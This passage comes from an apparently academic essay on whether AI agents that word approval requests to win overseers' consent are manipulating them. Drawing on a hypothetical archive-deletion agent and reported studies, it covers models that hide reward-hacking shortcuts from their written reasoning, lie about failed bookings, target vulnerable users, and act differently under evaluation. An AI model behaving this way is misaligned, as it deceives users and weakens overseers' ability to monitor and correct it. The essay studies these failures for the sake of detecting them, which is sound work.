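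The two approaches can overlap, because an interpreter may also take a system's internal workings into account. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes using everything we know about a model's computations to work out its goals and beliefs. The eventual aim is *thought logging*, a running record of these goals and beliefs. His sample log for a chess program lists the goal of winning, a judgment that a certain move will win (with 80% confidence), and then the goal of making that move. A log for the storage agent might list the goal "the overseer approves" and the judgment "A is more likely to get approval" just before the agent sends A. Such a log would be excellent evidence of an aim, but no existing method can produce one reliably.

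The philosopher Iwan Williams has examined whether anything inside current models resembles an intention. Friedman and Duede list the five features he looks for:

- An intention has the function of making the world match its content.
- It can concern an outcome some way off in time.
- Its content can be abstract, so that several different actions would satisfy it.
- It commits the agent, which means that it is fairly stable and resists reconsideration.
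- It forms part of larger plans.

Williams considers two candidates. *Function vectors* are internal patterns that carry a task over from a few examples to a new case, and *output features* directly affect which word the model produces next. He thinks both plausibly have the first and third features of intention and show some sign of the second, but he is less sure about commitment and planning. For example, a model that has settled on "hat" as the last word of a couplet may still be influenced by "cat" as it writes the line. Williams concludes that if these states are intentions, they are intentions in a different sense from ours. Friedman and Duede reply that people also keep a plan B in mind, which can affect how they carry out plan A.

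For a single question about archives, the first feature matters most, because an agent can choose A to get a yes without planning anything further. Commitment and planning matter more if the agent keeps asking after each refusal.

### Reasons for doubt

One objection is that language models are too inconsistent to have beliefs or desires, since they may give different answers when someone rephrases a question. Chalmers replies that people also make mistakes and sometimes have no definite belief, and that a model's stable answers could still reflect beliefs. By the same reasoning, an agent that slants its questions only after certain instructions may want approvals only in some contexts.

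Another objection is that a model may only be playing a character, so any desires belong to the character. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* warns that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to role-play. This matters for predicting an agent's behaviour, because a character can vanish when the prompt changes. Role-play is a weaker defence against a charge of manipulation, because a model that plays a pushy assistant to a real overseer can get files deleted, whereas an actor who plays a swindler on stage takes nobody's money.

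Sceptics also question the evidence from inside models. Researchers often look for beliefs with a *probe*, a small program that they train to use a model's internal activity to predict something, such as whether a statement is true. Friedman and Duede describe how Levinstein and Herrmann tested a well-known probe trained on affirmative statements and found that it failed on negated ones, so it had apparently learned something other than truth. Later probes do better, but it is still unclear whether models use what these probes find to produce their answers. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, think models have internal representations but say there is only inconclusive evidence that models are disposed to act on desires.

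The most general doubt is that the evidence may fit more than one interpretation. An agent that sends A might want approvals and believe A gets them, or it might want to inform overseers and believe A is the clearest wording. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026) argues that several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires may fit everything about a system equally well. A thought log would then depend partly on the interpreter's choices. Further tests could separate the two interpretations of the storage agent. If two interpretations predicted the same wording in every possible situation, the choice between them would not affect how to protect overseers, though it might affect whether we call the agent manipulative.

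### Generalised desires

Thormann avoids the question of whether models have real beliefs and desires by defining weaker versions of them. A system has a *generalised belief* and a *generalised desire* if two conditions hold:

1. One state represents how things are and another represents an outcome. Together they function to cause behaviour that tends to bring about the outcome if the first state is accurate.
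2. Either state can change while the other stays the same, and the system then behaves differently.

"Function" means much the same here as in Klenk's account. An animal's warning call fails the second condition if it always triggers the same flight, because the information that a predator is near can't be separated from the instruction to flee. A thermostat meets the condition because it has a temperature reading and a target, and changing either can change whether it turns on the heating.

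To apply this to the storage agent, suppose the company also has auditors who distrust reassuring figures. Of 100 auditors, 45 approve when asked A and 60 when asked B ("3% of these archives will be needed"). Ordinary overseers still approve 70 times with A and 50 times with B. Suppose also the company can change the agent's goal from clearing the archives to keeping them. The table shows which wording each of three agents would use.

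| Agent | Ordinary overseers | Auditors | Ordinary overseers, when the goal is to keep the archives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends A by reflex | A | A | A |
| Uses the wording that overseers understand best | B | B | B |
| Uses the wording most likely to get the answer it seeks | A | B | B |

The first agent may have learned A because training rewarded approvals, which would make its questions manipulative by Klenk's functional standard. But its behaviour gives no sign of a generalised desire for approvals, because it doesn't respond to the overseer or the goal. The third agent's behaviour does give such a sign, because it uses the same information about ordinary overseers to get approvals under one goal and refusals under the other.

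The least demanding intent-based accounts require only an aim to secure a particular answer. A generalised desire for a yes and a generalised belief that A will help to get it seem enough to meet that requirement. On Noggle's account, the agent would also have to represent the overseer as giving the 3% too little attention. Thormann's framework can accommodate this, because it allows generalised beliefs about what other people believe.

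The weaker notion may also be too easy to satisfy. Software that tests web pages records which version sells most, and its owner can often switch the target from sales to sign-ups. The software could therefore have a generalised desire for sales. People who think that a manipulator must understand what it is doing will not accept this as the kind of aim that manipulation requires. Thormann concedes that real beliefs and intentions matter more in a system that has them. Generalised desires still help predict how an agent will word its next question, even if they don't make the agent a suitable target for blame.

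### Changes in wording

Developers could run the comparison in the table as an experiment by changing the overseer or the reward and checking whether the wording changes too. They would learn very little from a single question, because the first and third agents both send A to ordinary overseers. They wouldn't learn much more from one pair of questions, because an agent that tossed a coin each time would send A to an ordinary overseer and B to an auditor in a quarter of all pairs. But it would do this in ten pairs out of ten only about once in a million attempts.

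Ten such pairs are unlikely to arise by chance, but they could have an innocent explanation. The agent might be trying to inform everyone and have learned that ordinary overseers find the larger figure clearer, while auditors want to see the risk. Changing the agent's goal helps test this, because an agent that only wanted to be clear would have no reason to change the wording it gives ordinary overseers. A consistent pattern can therefore show what an agent is aiming for, but it can't prove why the agent chose A in a particular case, since even an approval-seeking agent may sometimes copy a figure without comparing wordings.

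Friedman and Duede argue that research on language models should start by observing how the models behave in varied situations. Researchers could vary a model's training, its instructions, the prompts, the tools it can use and how much of the conversation it can see. They compare this with research on electric fish, where scientists discovered how the fish filter certain signals only after observing them catch prey.

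This evidence is weaker when a model suspects it is being tested. An approval-seeking agent might send B whenever it thinks developers are watching and go back to sending A in ordinary use. Friedman and Duede acknowledge that behavioural tests must allow for systems that change their behaviour when they detect that they are being observed. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers both awareness of being evaluated and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of whether a model could help people make weapons.

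The problem mostly affects reassuring results. If an agent slants its questions even though it may suspect a test, developers still have reason to worry, unless it took the test as an invitation to role-play. If it asks neutral questions throughout, they have learned less than it seems. They could compare its wording in the test with its wording in ordinary use, where it has less reason to suspect a test. A large difference would suggest that the test didn't capture how it usually asks questions.

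### Internal activations

An investigator with access to the model can look at its *activations*, the numbers it computes while it writes a question. Finding that they represent "overseer" and "approval" would not show that the model wants approval, because it might be predicting approval or aiming not to press for it. Chalmers similarly notes that a model in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans".

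Probes are harder to build for goals than for facts. In a study of a model that plays the board game Othello, researchers could train probes to read the positions of the pieces because they already knew those positions. They then altered the activations so that a black piece registered as white, and the model made moves that suited the altered board. This is much better evidence than a correlation because it shows that the model used the information. Nobody has a similar list of a model's known goals to train a probe on.

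Researchers can partly get around this by giving a model a goal. Thormann describes an experiment by Yang and colleagues (2024), who instructed models either to answer honestly or to lie about true and false statements. The four combinations of instruction and truth value produced distinguishable patterns of activation. When the researchers replaced late activations from the lying condition with those from the honest one, the models gave honest answers, so the replaced activations had helped to cause the lies. But the experiment does not show whether the models chose their lies by predicting what the listener would believe. A model that obeys an instruction to lie may also work differently from one that has learned to slant questions without being told to.

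Thormann proposes a more direct test. Researchers would look for a representation of someone acquiring a false belief, check whether it is active when the model gives a deceptive answer, and interfere with it to see whether the model becomes worse at deceiving. For the storage agent, they could look for a prediction that the overseer will approve. Suppose the agent normally uses A 97% of the time, but only 50% of the time when they suppress this prediction. That would suggest the agent was choosing A because it expected approval, provided suppressing an unrelated state did not have the same effect.

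The intervention is necessary because a model can represent something without acting on it. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) found that all six models tested represented what a user was trying to accomplish with a message, but three did not act on it in their ordinary replies. An agent could likewise represent that A will get a yes but choose A because it is short.

Activations are unusually useful for studying a single question an AI system has asked. Researchers who saved the prompt can rerun it with one internal state changed and everything else the same, which they can't do with a human administrator. But they first need many other questions to establish what that state represents, and the result applies only to the questions they rerun. To conclude that the agent generally aims to get approvals, they would have to find the same state influencing its wording across different overseers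 and tasks.

### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If the storage agent wrote "A usually gets a yes, so I'll use A" and then sent A, this would be the plainest evidence of an aim that an investigator could find in a single case. Because the reasoning is in ordinary language, the investigator could read it without training a probe.

*CogManip* uses this kind of evidence to test for manipulation. In each of the benchmark's 1,000 scenarios, a model spends four turns advising a user played by another AI model. Each turn, the tested model produces a private thought and a reply, and the user sees only the reply. Judges read both and score the conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulative strategies, using the thoughts to help identify "latent strategic intentions". Of the 13 models tested, four had average totals above 30 out of 150.

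These thoughts are weaker evidence of the models' own aims than they may seem. Each scenario includes a hidden instruction that gives the tested model its main objective, so a thought about steering the user may just restate that instruction. The researchers found that changing the instructions strongly affected the tactics of one model, DeepSeek-V3.2. *CogManip* can therefore show what a model does when given a questionable objective, but not whether it would adopt one unprompted. Since the judges see the thought and the reply together, a high score might reflect a manipulative reply or a harmless reply with a suspicious thought behind it. Scoring the replies separately would show how much the thoughts affect the scores.

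The results also suggest that a model can use a strategy with a hidden aim without lowering the user's resistance. *CogManip* classes "tactical deception" and "strategic sandbagging" as strategies with hidden aims, and they were two of the three most common strategies. Higher scores for emotional blackmail were associated with lower resistance from the simulated user, but higher scores for these two strategies were not. This is only weak evidence, because the correlations are between averages and the users were not people.

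A model's written reasoning may misstate or leave out what led to its answer. Chalmers cites work by Turpin and colleagues (2023) in which models often gave false reasons for their answers. He adds that if a system doesn't normally reason in writing, reasoning it writes on request may play no part in its behaviour.

Training can make the reasoning less informative. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an example from Google's safety report. Google analysed a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on what a model wrote in its reasoning. The model could earn reward by taking shortcuts instead of doing its tasks properly. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to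 36.4%. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46. Someone who read only the reasoning could have thought that the model was improving, because the number mentioned fell from about 89 to about 80. Similarly, if developers penalised the storage agent for writing about approval rates, it might write about them less but still ask the same slanted questions.

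We can use these shares to illustrate how likely an agent is to be seeking approvals when its reasoning doesn't mention them. Suppose half of all agents that send A choose it for the approvals, and the other half have innocent reasons and never mention approvals. If the approval-seeking agents don't mention their aim 11.2% of the time, an agent whose reasoning doesn't mention approvals has about a 10% chance of seeking them. If they don't mention it 36.4% of the time, the chance is about 27%.

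If an agent has learned not to mention approvals in its reasoning, it may omit them every time, so ten questions in a row without a mention could be little more reassuring than one. Cheng also reports that one earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, has very strong control over what it writes in its reasoning. An explicit statement of an aim is still informative, especially if the agent makes it repeatedly without prompting and changes the wording of its questions to suit that aim. Developers who want to keep this source of evidence have a reason not to penalise an agent for what it writes in its reasoning.

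## Whether framing effects that nobody aimed at count as manipulation

Even if investigators could always find out why an agent chose its words, philosophers would disagree about which choices are manipulative. Suppose five agents each send wording A ("97% of these archives will never be needed") to 100 overseers, 70 of whom approve, and we know why each agent sent it:

- The *coin-tosser* picked at random between A and B ("3% of these archives will be needed").
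- The *imitator* copied a habit from maintenance requests that people wrote.
- The *approval-trained agent* sends A because its training rewarded approvals. It represents no aim and predicts nothing about the overseer.
- The *brevity agent* foresees that A will get extra approvals, but chose it to save words.
- The *approval-seeker* chose A to get the extra approvals.

The coin-tosser, the imitator and the brevity agent need an answer, but they can carry on equally well after a yes or a no.

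| Agent | Intent-based accounts | Effect-based account | Indifference account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-tosser | No | Yes | No |
| Imitator | No | Yes | No, unless people kept the habit because it worked |
| Approval-trained agent | No | Yes | Yes |
| Brevity agent | No, unless foreseeing an effect counts as intending it | Yes | No, unless it also wants a yes |
| Approval-seeker | Yes | Yes | Yes |

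The intent-based verdicts use the least demanding accounts, which require only that the agent chose its wording to get a particular answer. The effect-based verdicts use Tarsney's definition, with B as the baseline. Under this definition, all five agents get the same verdict because A has the same effect on overseers whoever sends it.

The accounts agree only about the approval-seeker. They differ most on the approval-trained agent and the brevity agent. The approval-trained agent sends A because of A's effect on overseers, although nothing in the agent represents that effect. The brevity agent represents the effect but would send A even without that effect.

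### Chance and habit

Tarsney's definition classifies the question, not the agent, so it can count a coin-tosser's question as manipulative even if it sounds odd to say that a coin-tosser manipulates people. Klenk thinks the words of a message rarely settle whether it is manipulative. "You promised to give it to me!" can be part of a guilt trip or of an innocent conversation, and he doubts that anyone could reliably tell which without knowing the speaker's motive or how the message came about. Tarsney could answer that he considers a sentence's effect on people as well as its words. But the coin-tosser and the approval-seeker have the same effect on overseers, so anyone who wants to treat them differently has to look at where the question came from.

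If administrators used to write "97% will never be needed" because it got requests through, the wording survived because of its effect on readers, and the imitator inherited it. We could then say that the imitator's habit has the function of winning approvals. It is less natural to say that the imitator itself has this function, because it would keep sending A to auditors who distrust reassuring figures and approve more often when asked B.

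It can be hard to tell a copied habit from one that training rewarded. Carroll and colleagues mention that language models often sound authoritative when they are wrong. Confident language may have fooled the people who rated the models' answers, or the models may have picked up the tone from human writing. Comparing a model before and after it trains on ratings would help separate the two explanations. If the storage agent used A for 80% of its questions before developers rewarded approvals and 81% afterwards, it was mostly following a habit, whereas a rise from 50% to 97% would be better explained by the reward.

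### The argument that some framing is unavoidable

Philosophers have argued about deliberate framing for years in connection with *nudges*. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein introduced this term for subtle, non-coercive influences that someone deliberately adds to a decision so that people choose better. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, some defenders of nudges argue roughly as follows:

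1. A physician has to describe an operation by its survival rate or its fatality rate, and a cafeteria manager has to put some food at eye level.
2. Whatever they do will often push people in some direction.
3. It is therefore not manipulative to choose the direction deliberately.

The first two steps are also true of approval prompts. They are a good defence of the coin-tosser, which had to use one of two wordings and favoured neither. But the conclusion doesn't follow, since the physician, who has to use some framing, can still avoid picking one because it gets more signatures.

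The encyclopedia's reply is the case of Jones. He cannot avoid bumping into people on a crowded subway car, but that does not excuse him for deliberately bumping a rival for a job out of the door. A defender of nudges might object that Jones wants to harm his rival, while the physician wants to help the patient. This difference is real, but it changes the argument. The physician's excuse would now be that the framing does some good, rather than that framing is unavoidable, and that good has to be shown case by case.

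The defenders have a better argument, which is that if a questioner has to use some wording, choosing it at random isn't obviously more respectful than choosing it with thought. The coin-tosser gets 60 approvals on average, though only 40 overseers would endorse the deletion after a full briefing. An agent that deliberately chose B, because it leads fewer people to approve something they would reject, would get 50. It would be choosing its words for their effect, but not to get a particular answer, much like a passenger who turns sideways to bump into fewer people. So the subway case shows only that the need to use some framing cannot excuse a framing chosen to push people towards the answer the questioner wants. It does not show that deliberate framing is always manipulative.

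### Knowing about an effect and leaving it alone

The subway case contrasts an accident with a shove, and the brevity agent's behavior is neither. In a closer comparison, Jones is wearing a large rucksack. He knows that it hits someone whenever the car sways. He doesn't want to hit anyone and could take it off in two seconds, but he leaves it on. He isn't shoving people, but he can't excuse himself by saying that the car is crowded.

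The brevity agent could also do better with a slightly longer question. Suppose it could have used wording C: "97% of these archives will never be needed and 3% will. Delete them?" C has 13 words and A has 10. Suppose also that 45 of 100 overseers approve when asked C, and that the 40 who would endorse the deletion approve whichever question they get. Then A produces 30 mistaken approvals and C produces 5. If the extra words take each overseer one second to read, C prevents 25 mistakes with 100 seconds of added reading, or 4 seconds per mistake.

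Preventing the last 5 mistakes would take much more time. A two-hour briefing for every overseer would take 200 hours, or 40 hours for each mistake. There must therefore be a limit to how much effort a questioner is obliged to spend removing an effect it knows about. It seems reasonable to expect the agent to use C, but not to expect a briefing before every routine deletion, though a company might want one if losing a file could do serious harm.

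The brevity agent ignores an effect that it could very easily reduce. Someone who counts indirect intent could call this manipulative, because an agent that sends A to enough overseers can be almost certain of changing somebody's answer. Under most intent-based accounts it would not be manipulative, since the agent would have sent A even if A had lost approvals. Baron's recklessness account does not apply either, because it requires the aim of getting a particular answer, and the brevity agent has no preference between a yes and a no.

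Real agents usually do have such a preference, because they ask for permission to get on with a task. Suppose the brevity agent wants a yes and still chooses A only to save words. It now seems to meet both of Klenk's conditions for manipulation, because it is trying to get the overseer to approve and doesn't care whether its wording reveals any reason to do so. But a coin-tosser that wants a yes would meet them too, even when the coin picks B, and calling it manipulative seems too harsh.

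The version of Klenk's account that refers to functions avoids this result, because A's effect on overseers doesn't explain why the coin-tosser or the brevity agent used that wording. It would therefore clear both agents of manipulation, including the brevity agent, which knowingly misleads 25 people to save three words. That fault is probably better called carelessness, which can still be serious. Using the longer question corrects the fault under either name.

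Knowingly leaving an effect in place can gradually become something closer to an aim. Suppose developers discover that wording A gets extra approvals and decide not to change it. A useful test is whether they would also have kept a wording that lost 20 approvals. Developers may correct only one kind of slant, because people complain when an agent's tasks stall but rarely when its requests are approved too easily.

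Suppose an agent has 100 badly worded questions, 50 of which happen to raise approvals and 50 of which lower them. The developers fix 40 of those that lower approvals and none of the others. Of the 60 that remain, 50 (83%) raise approvals. Nobody wrote any of these questions to win approvals, but their effect on approvals helps explain which ones are still in use.

Carroll and colleagues describe a similar possibility for recommender systems. A company may train each version of a system only on short-term measures, but its choices as it repeatedly retrains and adjusts the system might favour long-term manipulative strategies that increase its profits.

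### Learning to steer from users' ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) observed this kind of selection directly in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained language models over repeated rounds of conversation with simulated users, played by other AI models, which gave each reply a thumbs up or a thumbs down. After each round, training made well-rated behaviour more likely and badly rated behaviour less likely. The main experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training.

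Nobody told the model to manipulate anyone. The training method could find better-rated replies only through random variation in what the model wrote. In most of the settings, the model's behaviour was almost entirely unproblematic at the start, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. Some of the tactics may have come from habits copied from human writing, but they spread because of the ratings.

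In one setting, the model had to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error. Users could not see the error and tended to give a bad rating if the model mentioned it. The model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. It also learned to talk them out of travelling, with questions such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" A friend might ask the same question out of concern, but training reinforced it here because people who no longer want a ticket don't complain about not getting one.

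Williams and colleagues then tried to remove the problem by having another AI model reject harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting, this stopped the model from claiming false successes, but the model instead learned to divert users from booking, a subtler tactic that served the same purpose.

In another setting, users asked for something like therapy, and only some gave good ratings to harmful advice. The model learned to pick out these users even when they were just 2% of all users, and to encourage their harmful wishes while treating everyone else appropriately. It responded differently to two users whose descriptions were almost identical except for character traits.

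The users were simulated, and some of the settings were deliberately artificial. Lying about a ticket is also much worse than stating a true percentage favourably. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how often real training produces slanted questions. But it shows that selection by ratings can produce steering that no one planned. Williams and colleagues found similar changes in larger models, the largest of which was a Google model with 27 billion parameters.

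### Aim, function or neither

On Klenk's account, a wording has a function if its effect on people is part of the reason the agent uses it. The approval-trained agent's use of A meets this condition, even though training only adjusts numbers until certain words become more likely, because training would have settled on B if B had got more approvals. The coin-tosser's use of A doesn't meet it, because the coin would have picked A just as often if overseers had hated it. This difference answers the objection that a trained wording involves neither an aim nor a function, and that the agent therefore has no more to do with manipulation than the coin-tosser.

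It is harder to say whether training also gives the agent an aim. Carroll and colleagues cite a proposal to define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. The training process as a whole fits this definition. If the simulated travellers had rewarded honesty about errors, it would presumably have produced an honest booking assistant. The finished model may not fit, because once training stops, the approval-trained agent would keep sending A even if overseers came to prefer B. The combination of model, ratings and updates does adapt, and it can keep moving towards approvals even if the model has no aim of its own.

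This affects how we should interpret a common test, in which developers ban a slanted wording and see whether the agent replaces it with another. A replacement can look like a sign that the agent is pursuing something, even if the agent is only using its remaining wordings in the same proportions as before. Take the four wordings from earlier, which get 70, 66, 61 and 50 approvals out of 100, and suppose that each round of training multiplies an agent's use of a wording in proportion to the approvals it gets. If the agent starts by using all four equally often, then after ten rounds it will use them about 54%, 30%, 14% and 2% of the time and win about 67 approvals out of 100. If the developers then stop training and ban the most successful wording, and the agent uses the other three in the same proportions as before, it still wins about 64.

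Training had already made several slanted wordings common, and one of them replaced the banned one without the agent noticing the ban or looking for a substitute. A replacement therefore shows that something has selected for approvals, but not that the agent wants them. The filter experiment by Williams and colleagues is even weaker evidence of an aim, because the model kept training while the filter was in place.

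The model's selective treatment of users comes closer to an aim, because the model used information about the person to decide what to say. But it could have acquired one reflex for users who seem dependent and another for everyone else. Changing the model's goal, as in the earlier comparison of storage agents, would help distinguish an aim from a pair of reflexes.

Williams and colleagues also had the model write out its reasoning in private. The reasoning almost always justified harmful replies as being for the user's own good, and often showed a willingness to deceive users for their supposed benefit. Taken at face value, this suggests that the model intended to manipulate people, but the researchers drew no firm conclusion because written reasoning can misrepresent how a model reaches its answer.

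Another reason for caution is that a model could express a kindly motive that had little to do with why it sent a question. In their own results, the model did not write out any reasoning during training, but its reasoning still shifted towards excusing whatever the ratings had rewarded. Similarly, in Google's 2026 training run, a model wrote less about its shortcuts without taking fewer of them.

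Several writers about AI speak of manipulation or deception without a human-like aim. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) says that developers may intend an AI system to manipulate people, but that manipulation may also result from a badly specified training objective. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) bases its definition of deception on the study of signals between animals, and describes AI systems as inducing false beliefs that benefit the systems. But it also lists planning among the capabilities that deception requires, which seems to exclude an agent that sends A by reflex.

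Klenk also thinks there is a practical reason to prefer a definition that doesn't mention intention. When a person uses AI to write a misleading message, we can ask what that person intended, but as systems begin to find persuasive wording by themselves, there may be no such person to ask. He also suggests that calling a system manipulative could do good if it brings the system under public scrutiny or regulation. This is a reason to adopt the definition for its convenience, and people who think the word implies a scheme could reply that the label would mislead the public about what had happened.

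The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions another possibility: counting an algorithm as manipulative if its designer took too little care to keep it from influencing people manipulatively. This places the fault with the designer, who could have corrected the problem. But suppose two companies train identical agents on approvals, and only one tests how overseers understand the questions, though its test happens to miss the problem. On this view, only the careless company's agent is manipulative, although both agents send A for the same reason and overseers make the same mistakes. The designer's care seems more relevant to who deserves blame than to what the agent is doing.

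The approval-trained agent is more like the approval-seeker than the coin-tosser, because approvals explain its wording and further training on approvals would keep pushing it in the same direction. That makes it reasonable to call its questions manipulative. Calling the agent a manipulator is riskier, because people would then expect cunning from something that may be unable to adapt to the next overseer.

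### A coding agent that often offered to stop

Records of real agents rarely show which of the five descriptions fits. In *Ask, Don't Equip*, Oliaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied a coding agent that spent weeks speeding up kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. In the sessions that used Claude Code, the agent asked its human supervisor 35 structured questions, 24 of which (69%) included an option to accept the current state or stop. A program called a Stop hook checked the goal whenever the agent tried to finish, and sent it back to work 59 times. The researchers conclude that autonomous agents "seek closure".

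The agent may have worded its questions so that it could finish early, but the count of 24 also has less suspicious explanations. Engineers often ask whether a result is good enough when they report progress, and the agent may have copied them. Its training may have rewarded finishing tasks, or the agent may have been trying to save the supervisor time and money.

The agent may also have sincerely believed that no more progress was possible. In one case, it had concluded that the hardware limited how fast a kernel could run, and an AI judge had twice accepted this. When the human asked whether the limit was real, the agent raised the kernel's speed from 0.84 to at least 0.95 times the competing kernel's. It then wrote in its notes that the earlier conclusion was wrong. Offering to stop at that supposed limit would have been bad advice, but it could have been an honest mistake.

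The agent included the option of stopping in 24 of its 35 questions, and this should be compared with the number of occasions on which stopping was a sensible choice. If there were 24 of these, the agent offered the option as often as it should have, but if there were only 5, at least 19 of its offers were out of place. An agent that tossed a coin before each question would include the option 24 or more times only about 2% of the time, but there is no reason to think that an agent without an aim would include it half the time.

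Offering an option to stop doesn't by itself slant a question. It reminds the supervisor that they are free to stop, and leaving it out might steer them towards letting the agent continue. To find a slant, we would need to know whether the agent listed stopping first, recommended it, or described further work as hopeless. The count also isn't enough to decide whether the question was manipulative on the effect-based account, because it covers what the agent offered, not what the supervisor chose or would have chosen without that option.

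The timing of the offers would be better evidence. The Stop hook kept the agent from ending its work at will, so asking the human to accept the result may have become its most promising way to finish. If the offers became more common each time the hook sent the agent back to work, and were rare in sessions without a hook, they would look like a way to get permission to stop. If they were equally common in both kinds of session, habit would be a better explanation.

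## Experiments on whether an aim to influence predicts the effect

Experiments on people suggest that the aim to influence an answer and the effect of doing so often occur without each other, so intent-based and effect-based accounts can disagree about real cases. Wording changes people's answers even when the person asking doesn't mind which answer they give, and a model that uses more manipulative tactics doesn't reliably change more minds.

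### Wording that works whatever the asker wants

The best-known example comes from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice* (1981). Participants imagined an outbreak expected to kill 600 people and chose between two programmes. Some read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Others read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. The programmes are the same in both versions, and each saves 200 people on average. According to Gaines's *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic* (2025), about 70% of participants who read about lives saved chose the certain programme, compared with only 20% of those who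 read about deaths.

Tversky and Kahneman wrote two versions because they expected choices to shift, but they had no reason to want any particular participant to pick the certain programme. In that respect they resembled the storage agent that tosses a coin to choose between A ("97% of these archives will never be needed") and B ("3% of these archives will be needed").

Later experiments have mostly found a smaller effect. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) cites a meta-analysis of more than 40 similar experiments in which 63% of people chose the certain programme when it was described as a gain and 41% when it was described as a loss. Another project varied the topic, the numbers and the layout, and still found a gap of about 26 percentage points. The effect also appeared in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, a project that repeated classic psychology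 experiments with 6,344 people in 36 samples. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* combines 146 experiments with 49,564 participants and reports that framing also has a moderate average effect on moral judgments, though the effect shrinks after a correction for publication bias.

The disease problem doesn't always produce the effect, however. Gaines put a version about COVID-19 restrictions to 1,000 Americans in autumn 2020 and found a gap of about 5 points, which was not statistically significant. Most of the 11 other estimates Gaines collected from the same year showed the effect. An effect that is reliable on average can still be absent for a particular question, so a developer who wants to know whether A gets more approvals than B has to test both.

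It is probably fairer for an agent to state both figures, but doing so may itself influence people's choices. In one experiment that Kühberger describes, the framing effect disappeared when the description of the certain programme included both numbers (200 saved and 400 dead). But when Gaines tried a version with both numbers, people chose the certain programme slightly more often than with either number alone.

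The archive question also differs from the disease problem because it describes one option in two ways and involves no gamble. Psychologists call this *attribute framing*, and the usual example is ground beef labelled "80% lean" or "20% fat". Kühberger considers the evidence for it positive but thinner. In a meta-analysis on food, framing had a large effect on people's attitudes (0.82 standard deviations) and almost none on what they intended to do (0.05). People respond to an approval prompt with a decision, so its wording might matter less than studies of opinions suggest. But in the lung-cancer experiment by McNeil and colleagues, people chose a treatment, and the wording moved that choice by 17 points.

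An older survey experiment used questions that are closer to a request for permission. In 1941, Rugg asked some Americans whether the country should allow speeches against democracy and others whether it should forbid them. 62% said it should not allow them, but only 46% said it should forbid them. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* repeated this experiment too, and the effect was larger than Rugg's. If the effect carries over to AI agents, "Do you want to stop me deleting these archives?" would get fewer refusals than "May I delete these archives?", regardless of which answer the agent wanted.

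### Leading questions from a chatbot

Questions can also change what people remember. In a classic study by Loftus and Palmer, people who had watched a car accident estimated the cars' speed differently depending on whether the question used "hit", "contacted" or another verb. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an AI interviewer could have a similar effect. The researchers showed 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery. Three groups then answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which were misleading. One of these was about a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had come on foot.

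The first of these groups filled in an online form. A second group got the same questions from a scripted chatbot, and a third from a chatbot that ran on a language model and commented on each answer. A control group got no questions. Everyone then took a memory test. On the five misleading points, the control group had false memories 10.8% of the time, compared with 21.6% after the form, 26.8% after the scripted chatbot and 36.4% after the language model. A week later the figures were, in the same order, 20.4%, 29.2%, 28.4% and 36.8%.

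An online form has no aim, yet it doubled the rate of false memories. The scripted chatbot did not differ significantly from the form. The language model induced more false memories than either, probably because of its comments, since the questions were the same. Chan and colleagues had instructed it to agree with people's answers and reinforce them. When someone accepted the false detail about the car, it congratulated them and added that the camera had probably captured the vehicle.

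That instruction doesn't mention misleading anyone, and the same chatbot would presumably have reinforced correct answers too. An agent can therefore mislead people badly while aiming only to be agreeable. In this case, the researchers were the ones who intended to mislead, since they deliberately wrote false details into the questions. This is also more than a framing effect, because the false details gave people wrong information as well as an emphasis.

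Other recent studies of AI interviewers vary something other than the interviewer's aim. *Can AI interview?* (2026) randomly assigned people to a human or an AI interviewer, both working from identical instructions in the same chat window, so it can show whether it matters who asks. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, still lists the effects of interviewer behaviour, such as humour, small talk and affirmation, as a subject for future research.

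### More manipulative tactics, often the same effect

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, published in March 2026, is the largest of these experiments. It tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, who considered a question of public policy, an investment or a health supplement. Participants rated their opinion from 0 to 100, learned more about the topic, and rated it again. They could then act on their opinion, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their payment.

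Two groups learned about the topic by chatting for at least five turns with the model, which had a covert goal of moving each participant towards one side. For one group, the researchers also told the model to use specific manipulative tactics. For the other, they specified no tactics and told it not to deceive anyone or make up facts. A third group read information cards with no AI involved, and these cards also favoured one side.

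In the policy conversations, the model used manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, in 30.3% of its responses when it was instructed to use them and in 8.8% when it was given only the goal. These rates are approximate because another AI model counted the cues, and it was much less accurate on borderline cases than on clear ones. The researchers did not report these rates for finance or health.

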